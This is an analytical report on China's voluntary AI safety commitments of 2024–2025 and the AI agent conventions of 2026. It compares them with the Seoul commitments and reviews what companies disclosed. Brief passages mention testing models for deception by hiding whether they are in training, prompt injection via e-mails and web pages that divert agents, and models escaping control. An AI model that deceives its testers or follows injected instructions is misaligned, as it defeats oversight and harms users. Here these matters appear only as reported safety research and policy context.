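Singer argued in January 2025 that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones, because both texts promise red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, internal safety organisations, and research, in similar and sometimes identical language. Singer does not see the domestic branding as an objection, since China often launches its own project before joining an international one. For example, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Singer thinks ideas last longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace them to Chinese roots.

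The later *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) goes further, stating that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those of Seoul. This is not independent support, because Singer is also an author of the earlier work. Concordia AI is more cautious and finds a notable match with international priorities only in Commitment VI, on frontier research.

The wording can be tested against the two English texts.

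| Seoul | China | Strength as evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming before release or update | Weak: a common term, and the Chinese text omits severe threats and outside testers |
| Risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle" | Risk management over the whole life cycle | Weak: AIIA's 2019 draft already refers to the life cycle |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic" risk baselines | Moderate: a similar idea with much less content |
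| Cybersecurity to protect model weights | Security of data, hardware and software | Weak: it protects different things |
| Reports on capabilities, limitations and domains of use | Information on capabilities, "applicable fields" and limitations | Strong: the same three items |
| Research on the societal risks of frontier AI | Frontier safety research, including on bias | Moderate: a similar purpose, with different examples |
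| AI to help address "the world's greatest challenges" | AI that helps with "the most pressing challenges faced by society" | Strong: an unexpected promise in a safety text |

The last match is the most revealing. A promise to build useful AI does not make a model safer, so a committee that started from a list of risks would have had little reason to include it. Both texts also list the five matching items in the same order: red-teaming, security, reports on what a model can do, research, and society's challenges. If all 120 possible orders were equally likely, the chance of a match would be less than 1 per cent. The real chance is higher, since it is natural to put testing before research and good works at the end, but the shared order still makes pure coincidence hard to believe.

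However, little of the Chinese text matches the Seoul text word for word. The shared expressions are mostly single terms such as "red-teaming" or "limitations". Some of the similarity may also come from translation, since a translator would naturally choose English words that foreign readers knew from Seoul.

The closest matches also suggest a source older than Seoul, because they all come from the sentence that repeats the eight White House promises of 2023. CAICT knew of those promises and could have used the American list directly. The Chinese text weakens or omits Seoul's main additions, the thresholds and the promise to stop. Commitment I does resemble Seoul's paragraphs on assigning responsibility and explaining how a company reduces risks. But these are standard features of risk management, and AIIA's safety committee had previewed its own risk framework in December 2023, five months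 before Seoul.

Four of the eight American promises have a clear counterpart in the Chinese text (red-teaming, reports on capabilities, research and social benefit), and the cybersecurity promise has a partial one. The other three have none: sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find flaws and marking AI-generated content. "Closely mirror" is therefore too strong. The promise to mark AI-generated content may be missing because Chinese law already required such labels. The drafters very probably worked from a Western list of promises, either Washington's or Seoul's, and adopted the parts they could use.

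Singer's point about branding adds little to this, because if similar wording shows that China copied Seoul and different wording shows that it disguised the copying, no text could count against the theory. The example of the Bletchley Declaration at least leads to the prediction that Chinese companies would go on to sign the international text. Sixteen of the seventeen had not signed in Seoul, and only two of those sixteen had signed by September 2025, when CAICT still counted twenty signatories.

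### How much came from the Chinese conventions?

The preamble places the commitments within the Chinese practice of industry self-discipline. It says the companies are to act "through industry self-regulation", for which the 2025 revision uses the Chinese phrase 产业自律. The word for self-discipline, 自律, is also in the title of every convention. CAICT's 2026 report also describes the document as a product of industry self-discipline.

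But the report puts the Seoul Commitments in the same paragraph, and under the same heading, as CAICT's own document. It credits them to Britain's AI safety institute and states that the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release, although the Seoul text specifies none. CAICT evidently saw no difference in kind between the two documents. The word "self-discipline" is therefore weak evidence of which tradition the drafters were following. Chinese state radio also used it for the White House accord of 2026.

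The preamble's official phrases are more distinctive. The companies acknowledge that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". CAICT's risk report attributes the same phrase (难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战) to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The promise to support "high-quality development" with a high level of safety is also standard official language. The companies use these phrases to declare their agreement with state policy, as in *biaotai*, before they promise anything specific.

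A domestic origin would also explain why so much of the text concerns matters that regulators already policed. To register a public chatbot or image generator, a developer had to test its model against a bank of questions, give officials access before launch and get approval from both the provincial and the national regulator. According to Concordia AI, developers registered 238 systems in 2024, which brought the total to 302. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law covered much of Commitment III, so a signatory that had registered a chatbot and complied with both laws had already done a good part of what it promised.

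The rest would have been new for at least some companies. The official tests concentrated on political content, discrimination and similar concerns, whereas Commitment II also covers reliability in medicine or law. It also applies to models that a company sells only to other businesses. The measures for open-source models mattered particularly to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish models for anyone to download. The companies also promised research on uncontrollable agents, which the law hardly required in 2024. These promises go further than those of the 2002 internet convention, but words like "appropriate" and "realistic" let each company decide how much to do.

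The 2024 text departs from Chinese practice in other ways. It has none of the 2002 convention's articles on joining, leaving, complaints, mediation and expulsion, though the news convention of 2003 and AIIA's 2019 draft had hardly any procedures either. More unusually, its signatories do not promise to obey the law. The internet and search conventions both included that promise, as did the 2019 draft. The 2024 text also lacks the usual clause that lets the issuing body interpret the promises, so AIIA would have no stated authority to settle a disagreement between DeepSeek and a critic over what an "appropriate" measure was.

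These omissions make the document look more like the Seoul commitments, under which each company also judges its own compliance. They would also suit a text meant partly for foreign readers, who might find a promise to obey Chinese law less reassuring than Chinese officials would. But the Seoul signatories had to develop their own policies from the common text and publish them by a set date. The seventeen Chinese companies had no such requirement and only accepted the same six paragraphs from a state institute, which is much closer to how companies sign a convention.

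The evidence fits a mixed origin better than a purely American or purely Chinese one. Many of the promises resemble those American companies made in 2023, but the author, the official phrases and the way of collecting signatures are Chinese. The omissions are perhaps the best clue to the drafters' priorities. They dropped the Western provisions that could force a company to hold back a product and the Chinese provisions that could expose it to a complaint, which left commitments that were easy for a company in either tradition to sign.

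### The companies that signed both

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, while the other two signed the Chinese ones first. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent signed only the Chinese commitments.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments after they had signed the Chinese text, presumably because they expected something from foreign governments, customers or investors that a promise to AIIA could not give them. This suggests that the Chinese text was not a full substitute. Zhipu signed in the opposite order, which suggests that its Seoul promises, although stricter, were not enough to maintain its relations in China. The extra benefit of a second signature need not have been large, however, because signing requires so little.

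The start-ups' record weakens the explanation that the large companies refused to promise that they would stop. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. If a company could sign and then miss the deadline without serious consequences, the promise to stop gave companies little reason not to sign. Tencent or Alibaba may still have worried more than a start-up about breaking a promise in public, since they have more business to lose.

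The large companies may also have objected to the hosts. Huawei, which was under American sanctions, had little reason to seek the approval of Western governments, while a start-up looking for customers abroad might value it. But the Chinese government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it did not rule out texts from British-led summits. Some of the large companies may never have received an invitation, as Singer does not say which ones the organisers approached.

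No Chinese company signed only in Seoul, which might suggest that the domestic pledge was harder to refuse. The numbers are too small to show it. Suppose that 22 Chinese developers were important enough for either list, and that 17 of them signed at home. If three of the 22 were then picked at random to sign in Seoul, the chance that all three would also be on the domestic list is

17/22 × 16/21 × 15/20 ≈ 0.44.

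The overlap that actually occurred would therefore come up almost half the time even if there were no connection between the two decisions.

A Chinese text with thresholds and a promise to stop would be a better test of what Alibaba and Tencent objected to in 2024. If they signed it, their objection was probably to the foreign hosts, and if they didn't, it was probably to the content. The July 2025 revision added international cooperation and the misuse of frontier AI, but it did not add thresholds or a promise to stop, so it did not provide this test.

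## What the signatories disclosed, 2025 and 2026

The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 set no deadline for companies to show what they had done. CAICT, which had written the text, began collecting examples of company practice in March 2025 and presented the examples that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a revised text.

### Forty-three practices

CAICT and AIIA published the examples on a new website as brief summaries of 43 practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of the conference, also reported five new signatories on the site, bringing the total to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of large language models, and Moonshot and Baichuan were still not listed.

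CAICT's 2026 report attributes the disclosures to 18 companies but does not name them. If all 18 were signatories, the other four signatories contributed nothing. If each practice came from a single company, the contributors described an average of 2.4 practices each, although each had signed six commitments, most of which contain several promises.

The entries summarise how companies handle topics such as safety team structure, risk management, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency planning. Concordia AI found them relatively generic, with no detailed insight into what any one company does. Concordia AI was not neutral, since it had just published a much more demanding risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But its complaint is understandable, because if an entry on red-teaming only confirms that companies attack their models before release, it repeats Commitment II.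 Readers would learn more from the name of the model, the attacks that worked and what the company did about them.

The way CAICT collected the material is probably part of the explanation. The Seoul signatories were to write their own frameworks, whereas in China CAICT, a state institute, gathered the companies' answers and wrote summaries that had to suit a phone maker as well as DeepSeek.

The 2026 report also describes problems inside the companies. AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which has trouble getting a large corporate group's IT, research and legal departments to cooperate. Developers find it hard to turn abstract principles into rules they can apply. A safety department with these problems can more easily report that a rule exists than how well it works.

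Examples elsewhere in the report suggest what Chinese companies were willing to make public. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks. Tencent and Alibaba set up bodies to govern AI safety. The speech-technology company iFlytek checks its training platform's code and tries to break into the platform, looking for well-known flaws such as missing access controls. These measures are useful, and the iFlytek example is fairly specific.

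However, all the named examples for the most severe risks are foreign. The report uses OpenAI to illustrate how a company can limit deployment by level of risk. Its examples of tests for deceptive behaviour come from Anthropic, which misled a model about whether it was in training or in use, and the British group Apollo Research, which suggested disguising tests as routine tasks. CAICT wrote the report to promote a framework based on Chinese industry practice, so it would have had good reason to include a comparable test if a signatory had told it about one and agreed to publication.

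### The framework of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute for the electronics industry. The framework's first five commitments are essentially those of 2024.

The sixth, on frontier research, now also covers misuse. Companies are to assess the risk that people abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk scenarios. The framework does not define either phrase. In a speech at the same session, Yu warned more specifically that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

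The revision also dropped the 2024 promise to examine agents and AI in robots for "uncontrollable elements", and Concordia AI notes that the new version no longer mentions either technology. Companies that follow the 2025 wording have more reason to consider the risk from terrorists, but less reason to study whether their own agents obey instructions.

The drafters had a stricter example available. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions that released the framework, published its own risk framework with Concordia AI at about the same time. That document sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and a technical report applied them to 18 models. The commitments included none of this. The laboratory had little to lose by setting red lines for other people's products, whereas the signatories would have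 had to hold back their own.

Under the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies are to take part in global discussions on AI safety, share experience and good practice in managing risks, and teach the public to use AI. A company could meet much of this commitment by sending a representative to a conference.

As in 2024, the English preamble appeals to foreigners. The English in CAICT's announcement refers to "the trust of the international community", where the Chinese has only "social trust". The seventh commitment is to help close the "intelligence divide", which only the English version describes as "global". The announcement adds that foreign colleagues at the conference had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments.

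### Did companies sign the new version?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only AIIA's plan for later work, so companies could not have signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round.

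There was probably no second signing. In the preamble, the members of the CnAISDA network launch the framework in their own name. CAICT's announcement includes the full text in both languages but no list of companies, and its 2026 report links the 22 signatures to the December 2024 text. Concordia AI describes the new signatories as joining the original 17, although it mentions them in its list of changes to the commitments, which could suggest that they signed the new version. DeepSeek was one of the original 17, so its absence from the July document is not evidence that it withdrew or refused.

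The reader is less convincing on two other points. The framework is a set of seven promises, not a work plan, although CAICT announced follow-up work with it. CAICT's report also does not confirm that DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that disclosed their practices.

The "we" of the text are mainly universities and research institutes, yet in the English version of Commitment I they promise to set up risk teams "within the enterprise", which other organisations would have to do. An official from the state planning commission's innovation centre also said at the session that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", the first public confirmation of this by an official.

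CAICT said it would work with "the companies that have signed" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice. Companies that signed six promises in 2024 may therefore be expected to keep a seventh that they did not sign. The ISC did much the same in 2012, when it extended its search convention to companies that had joined only the internet convention.

### From disclosure to testing

CAICT named two ways of carrying out the framework, further disclosure and testing. Six months later, its 2026 report still described testing as a future step. The report said industry could use the self-discipline commitments, trials in closed environments and cooperation with third parties to make sure that what companies disclosed was true and worked in practice. It mentions no such check of the 43 practices.

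CAICT had the tools for at least part of the job. Its safety benchmark, which it runs through AIIA with more than 30 organisations, had grown to over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. A second version in 2025 added a category for frontier risks. But according to the report, testers in the industry had not agreed on methods, datasets or measures, so their results were hard to compare.

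A benchmark also can't check most of the disclosures. It can show whether a model resists an attack, which is some evidence of how well the company tested it. But to find out whether the company has a safety team or a workable emergency plan, someone would have to inspect documents and interview staff, as an auditor does.

CAICT also tested models separately from the disclosure programme. The ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports results from July 2025 for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. All three developers had signed the commitments, but the ratings do not prove that any of them broke a promise, because the commitments let each company choose its own baseline.

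ChinAI notes that CAICT leaves model names out of most of the results it reports. The 2026 report also omits them from its figures on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. It puts the rate above 10 per cent for language models and above 30 per cent for models that also handle images or other media. A regulator can still ask CAICT which model did badly, but customers can't, so the developer has little to fear from bad publicity.

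In 2026, CAICT started a new round of evaluations, and in July the authorities began to build a state-led safety benchmark for large models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. Both projects test models, and neither seems to check what the signatories disclosed. By late 2026 there was still no sign of a public comparison between a company's entry on the website and its conduct.

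### 857 releases

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of what nine Chinese developers disclose about individual models. It covers Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the main figures from a Reuters report, and *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives more detail.

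The researchers reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. They looked for published results on harmful answers, ways around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. They counted a result only if they could match it to a particular model version, so general statements about a company's safety policy did not qualify.

| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
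|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A safety result, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The third and last rows come from subtraction. The two accounts give a total of 31 releases with a result but dates for only 25, and they do not explain the 13 releases in the last row. Those 13 may be releases whose disclosures were too vague to match to a version.

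The 16 late results came out a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A late result is still useful for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can change or withdraw the model. It is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because by then thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot recall.

Even the early results were often narrow. Of the nine documents available at launch, four described how safely the model behaved. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were advancing fastest, but 93 per cent of their releases had no published result, hardly better than the overall figure.

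The count is a poor measure of whether companies kept their commitments, because the 2024 text calls for testing and general disclosure but not for published test scores. A signatory could meet those commitments by testing every model thoroughly and describing its approach in two paragraphs, even though SemiAnalysis would correctly record nothing for it.

The period also starts too early, because releases from 2021 to late 2024 came before there was a pledge to sign, and neither account separates them from later ones. The totals count a minor update the same as a flagship model. The nine companies made 857 releases, about 95 each, in under six years, so many must have been small models or variants, for which few developers anywhere would write a separate safety report. Without a similar count for American companies, the 3.6 per cent can't be compared with the Western disclosure scores, which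 were given to companies rather than releases.

Seven of the nine developers were among the first to sign, ByteDance through its cloud unit. Even if those seven produced every launch-time result, and all after signing, they produced only nine in 21 months. The commitments may have changed practices inside the companies, but they did not make it normal to publish test results with a model.

The two accounts give no figures by company, so they don't allow a comparison between the seven signatories and the two developers that had not signed, Moonshot and StepFun. Even with those figures, the comparison would be weak evidence of whether signing made a difference. If signing had nothing to do with how often companies published results, Moonshot and StepFun would still both rank in the bottom three of the nine one time in twelve. The signatories also include four large technology groups, which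 can afford more testers. Comparing only start-ups would leave three signatories against two non-signatories.

A company that did not sign the commitments may still care about safety. StepFun had not signed them, but its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists in Shanghai in July 2025. The statement called on frontier developers to provide assurances of safety and called for global red lines that others could verify. Both requests go beyond the commitments.

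### Zhipu delays a release

The clearest case of a signatory holding back a release came in August 2026, when Zhipu announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Because of this, it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay. According to SecurityLab, GLM-5.3 also came closer to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities than the other models in the count.

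This is consistent with Commitments I and II, which cover testing before release and "appropriate" measures for open models. It is less clear whether the commitments influenced the company's decision. Zhipu had also signed in Seoul, where it promised more. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, and two weeks is a short delay. Still, Zhipu accepted a delay that no Chinese rule seems to have required, which is better evidence of sincerity than its signing of either pledge.

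Zhipu had disclosed less about its previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, noted that the company had reported no agent security results for it, and therefore ran the tests itself. It hid malicious instructions in e-mails, calendar events and documents to see whether they would divert an agent from its task. For each model and task, it used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. Many Chinese models have public weights, so outsiders can test them even when the developer reports no results, though only after release.

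### Reports the public does not see

Defenders of the Chinese companies can argue that the companies report to regulators rather than to the public. China Economic Review and SecurityLab both caution that companies may have tested their models privately.

Developers have to register public chatbots with regulators, who therefore receive some test results that SemiAnalysis could not count.

The tests for registration deal mainly with content. Developers of the most advanced models face no compulsory test of dangerous capabilities, according to SecurityLab. In September 2026 the state standards committee TC260 published a new version of its AI safety framework. It discusses models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from a closed environment, but sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. A company's registration file therefore may not include a test of whether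 its model helps with biological weapons.

Companies could be sending such tests to officials voluntarily. No public evidence supports this, though there would be little if the reports were confidential. CAICT's ratings of the 15 models are not evidence either way, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish models for download, and CAICT could have tested those without the companies' help.

The companies might have stayed silent because they regard the regulator as their real audience, or because they did not run the tests. Officials could find out which by asking for the results, and CAICT could let the public do so by publishing the names behind its ratings.

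## The AI agent conventions of 2026

AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, spread quickly in 2026, and Chinese industry bodies wrote conventions setting rules for them. The Internet Society of China (ISC) issued one in July, and the Payment and Clearing Association issued another in August. CAICT and nineteen other organisations followed with a third in November.

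### The directive of May 2026

On 8 May, CAC, the state planning commission and MIIT issued implementing opinions on agents (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见), a policy directive available in English from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The directive defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

The directive mentions industry self-discipline twice. Under its basic principles, the governance of agents should fit existing policies and regulations, have clear red lines and include "industry self-discipline and self-governance". According to Xinhua, the directive also lists "strengthen industry self-discipline" (强化行业自律) among its security tasks. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a digest of Caixin's coverage, reports that this clause encourages self-regulation and credit evaluation, and calls for disciplinary action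 against companies that abuse the technology, deceive users, advertise falsely or conceal defects.

The directive also gives the user the final say and divides decisions into three groups: those only the user may take, those the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself.

Much of the rest promotes agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official linked the directive to a State Council target of over 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The official also named three risks: leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour.

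Companies had been reminded of the state's power just over two weeks earlier, when the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

### July: personal information

The ISC released its self-discipline convention on personal information protection for AI agents (智能体个人信息保护自律公约) on 13 July at the China Internet Conference, with 31 initial signatories. TechNode lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud unit among them. Officials from MIIT and SAMR attended the forum, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

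The main duty is to control risks at every stage of collecting, storing and processing personal data. For example, an agent booking a hotel needs the user's identity number, passes it to the hotel's agent, and may store it for the next trip. Tencent vice president Zhu Dianjun told 崔 that data no longer stay inside one application but move between models, tools, systems and users.

The Personal Information Protection Law already covered all three stages in general terms. The convention could have added most by specifying which company in such a chain is responsible for a leak, but the duties reported in the press do not include this. 凤凰网科技 describes the convention as filling a gap in specialised rules for agents, which would make it a substitute for regulation, at least for a while.

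For smaller companies, a signature was also good publicity. 凤凰网科技's headline names only one of the 31 signatories, the little-known Lianshang. In November, a headline from the business news site 界面新闻 singled out 深演智能, a company listed in Hong Kong, as a sponsor of that month's convention. Being seen alongside Tencent and Baidu helps such a company with customers and investors, even if no regulator notices.

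At the same forum, the ISC released a second convention, on mini-programs (small applications that run inside a larger one). Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu signed that too, which suggests that signing conventions was routine for them.

### August: payments

The payments convention imposes the firmest duties of the three. Xinhua reported on 24 August that the Payment and Clearing Association had written it under the central bank's guidance, because some members were already testing payments by agents and the industry had no common rules. The association called it a "flexible" form of governance, but the convention sets requirements for the association's members, not only for companies that choose to sign.

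Banks and payment companies already have to check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Under the convention, members are to explore a similar "know your agent" procedure. They also have to define what an agent may do and sign an agreement with the user that sets out each side's responsibilities. Transaction limits add another safeguard. If a user allows an agent to spend 200 yuan on groceries and a malicious web page causes it to attempt a 2,000 yuan payment, a limit can block the payment.

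Before launching a service in which agents start payments on their own, a member should notify the association. The member should also assess whether the service works, is secure and is ethically acceptable, and provide human support and a way to roll back if something goes wrong. Because the notice has a specified recipient and deadline, the association can tell who has failed to give it. In the 2024 commitments, companies promised to report vulnerabilities but did not say to whom.

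Members may not restrict users' choice through exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies. The ban on subsidies carries some antitrust risk, because an agreement among competitors not to subsidise customers can keep prices up. However, it covers only subsidies that restrict choice, which may be enough to keep it within the 2024 antitrust guidelines.

### November: eight measures

CAICT and companies drafted the convention on agent development (智能体发展自律公约), and the China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work. They released it on 4 November at a forum in Wuzhen where CAC's deputy head, Wang Jingtao, spoke. The table sorts the eight measures by whether they mainly promote the industry or restrain it.

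| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Improve the system of trust between agents | Both: verified identities help agents do business and help people hold their operators responsible |
| 2. Build infrastructure for connecting agents | Promotes the industry |
| 3. Make agents from different companies work together better | Promotes the industry |
| 4. Improve security | Restrains companies |
| 5. Improve governance | Restrains companies |
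| 6. Protect users' rights | Restrains companies |
| 7. Speed up the use of agents in all industries | Promotes the industry |
| 8. Share the technology widely | Promotes the industry |

By this count, half of the convention is industrial policy. 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位* (2026) quotes two of these measures. Under the convention's second measure, companies are to develop ways for agents to register, describe their abilities, find each other, understand requests and track the resources they use. Under its seventh, they are to make low-cost tools for building agents, fit agents into existing production systems and create "benchmark" applications. Companies that sell agents would want to do most of this anyway.

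The fourth measure deals with security. Signatories are to improve four kinds of technical protection:

- risk assessment that looks ahead, before an agent causes harm
- monitoring while the agent runs
- control over what it does
- an automatic cut-off (异常熔断, literally a fuse that blows when something is abnormal)

They are also to share information on risks and respond together. If one company discovers that a popular plug-in steals passwords, for instance, the others could block it before it steals from their own users. The stated aim is to prevent unauthorised actions, leaks of private data and loss of control over an agent's behaviour.

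How well a cut-off protects people depends on when it triggers. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, 100 of them harmful. A cut-off that stops 90 per cent of the harmful tasks and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others would prevent 90 harmful actions and interrupt 9,999 harmless ones. Users would complain about the interruptions, so the company would be tempted to make the cut-off less sensitive. The clause lets the company choose the sensitivity and does not specify who may restart an agent after the cut-off has stopped it.

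Tencent's Zhu described a stricter arrangement, in which the company's system automatically blocks high-risk operations, records data access and tool use, and allows people to intervene or stop an agent. A promise to meet that standard would have been easier to check than the convention's general wording, which lets a company say it has complied whether its cut-off is weak or strong.

The convention commits companies to guarding against loss of control over agents, whereas the 2024 commitments covered only research on it and the 2025 revision removed even that. But the convention mentions loss of control alongside data leaks and unauthorised actions, so the phrase may refer to an agent that deletes the wrong files and keeps going, as well as to an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

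### Directive, standard and convention

The conventions were part of a busy year of official rule-making on agents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Who was behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Implementing opinions on agents | CAC, planning commission, MIIT | Policy directive |
| Around the end of June | First national standards on connecting agents | State standards system | Technical guidance |
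| 13 July | Personal information convention | ISC | Self-discipline |
| Late July | Work begins on an agent security standard | State standards system, with China Mobile | Mandatory once adopted |
| 24 August | Payments convention | Payment and Clearing Association, guided by the central bank | Self-discipline, for members |
| 4 November | Agent development convention | CAICT, companies, China Federation of Internet Societies | Self-discipline |

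The official account, repeated by 财经网, is that the November convention carries out the directive's task on self-discipline, and the convention's wording supports this. Its security clause lists the same three risks (越权操作, 隐私泄露 and 行为失控) that CAC's official named in May, in the same words. The seventh measure's phrase for spreading agents through all industries, 赋能千行百业, also appears in the official's answers, but it is too common in Chinese policy documents to prove much.

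However, the convention does only part of what the directive calls for. None of its eight headings mentions credit evaluation or disciplinary action, although the measure on governance might leave room for them. According to 快科技, the sponsors said they would accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, which is much milder than the discipline envisaged in the directive.

For the second and third measures, companies could also draw on the national standards released around the end of June. These already covered identity, descriptions of abilities, discovery, cooperation and tool use, as 祝嫣然 (2026) reported in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*. Under the convention, companies promised to cooperate on these subjects. CAICT's vice president Wang Zhiqin had said in July that an internet of agents was still at an early, exploratory stage, so companies that promised to build it were committing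 to a goal more than to a finished design.

The mandatory standard could matter more than any of the conventions. The directive had supported mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport, but the project begun in July covers agents that serve the public in general. ITBear's *智能体安全强制性国家标准立项 筑牢AI产业安全防线新举措* reports that the standard will turn broad requirements into indicators that testers can measure. Agents would have to recognise risks, keep their decisions traceable and stop in an emergency. The project had only just received approval, so these requirements may still change.

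This order of events fits poorly with Singer's claim, made about AIIA's earlier work, that conventions lay the foundation for Chinese regulation. The state began work on the standard more than three months before the November convention. The July convention came only about two weeks before that work began, which was too short a time to try out its promises and learn from the results. A cut-off in the finished standard would not show that it borrowed from the November text, because an emergency stop was already planned in July.

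The November convention could still influence the details. China Mobile has a central role in drafting the standard, and its subsidiary China Mobile Internet helped draft the convention. If the finished standard requires companies to share risk information or check where plug-ins come from, the convention would be a plausible source, since ITBear's description of the project mentions neither requirement.

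### A text without binding force

Two days after the release, the Chinese business-data company Tianyancha wrote in *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), which the news site DoNews republished, that the convention was a non-binding industry self-discipline document. The company said its effect would depend on whether companies applied the rules in their products.

Tianyancha proposed three things to look for: whether users clearly know what they have authorised an agent to do, whether the system keeps the important records when agents work together, and whether someone can locate and stop an operation that goes wrong. A journalist could check the first by using a signatory's agent. Checking the other two would usually require access to the company's systems. Tianyancha also warned that a chain of agents can fail even if every part works normally by itself, for example when one agent misunderstands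 another's request. A company that tests only its own agent would miss such failures.

A court can still treat a convention as evidence of commercial ethics, even if the convention is not binding. For example, a phone maker's agent might open a shopping application and place an order there, and the application's owner might block it. In court, the phone maker could cite the promise to lower the barriers between agents. The owner could reply that the same text calls for equal negotiation and respect for everyone's "legitimate rights and interests", so the agent needed permission.

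Both sides of such a dispute helped draft the convention. Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi make phones, while Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance own many of the applications that a phone's agent would use. The wording may be so even-handed because neither side would give way. The 2012 search convention was a similar compromise, but it at least named a file, robots.txt, that companies had to respect.

### Was the 2024 text part of a series?

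CAICT drafted both the AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and the November convention, but in 2026 it was also one of the convention's twenty sponsors. Neither text is known to set deadlines or penalties.

The two groups of companies also overlap. 快科技 and 界面新闻 together name 19 of the 20 November sponsors, 18 of which are companies. Twelve of the 18 belong to groups that had signed the 2024 commitments by January 2026. The other six include the phone makers OPPO and Xiaomi and the finance company Du Xiaoman. Eight of the 17 original 2024 signatories are represented among the sponsors: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, ByteDance, China Mobile, Huawei, Qihoo 360 and Tencent.

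DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the four language-model start-ups among the original seventeen, are not among the named sponsors. They may have had less interest in a text about connecting phones, applications and payment services. Their absence still shows a difference between the projects, because the November list is weighted towards companies that control the devices and platforms where agents work rather than those that mainly develop models.

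The six promises of 2024 had little to do with industrial policy, apart from some language in the preamble. The November convention, like many Chinese policy documents, gives promoting the industry as much weight as restraining it. It also openly presents itself as carrying out a government task, whereas the 2024 text did not even mention that year's Party plenum.

The documents released at the Wuzhen forum also suggest that the convention was aimed at Chinese companies. Alongside it, the organisers released a separate cooperation initiative on the "intelligent internet". According to 崔, the initiative calls for open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards for agents and for shared infrastructure. A speaker from Siemens took part in the forum. The organisers thus had separate documents for international cooperation and for the conduct of Chinese companies, whereas in 2024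 a single text had served both purposes.

This makes the 2024 commitments look exceptional in their audience and the kind of promises they contain, but not in how they came about. The subject matter may explain some of the difference. After the Seoul summit, a foreign audience was waiting for a text on frontier models, but CAICT had no comparable foreign pledge to answer on connecting agents.

CAICT's choice of a convention is harder to explain by subject alone. It could have added agents to the commitments, which had already covered them once, and asked the 22 signatories to accept the new version. CAICT had promoted the commitments abroad as evidence of Chinese companies' voluntary action on safety. It instead chose a convention for the rules that Chinese companies were to apply to each other's agents.
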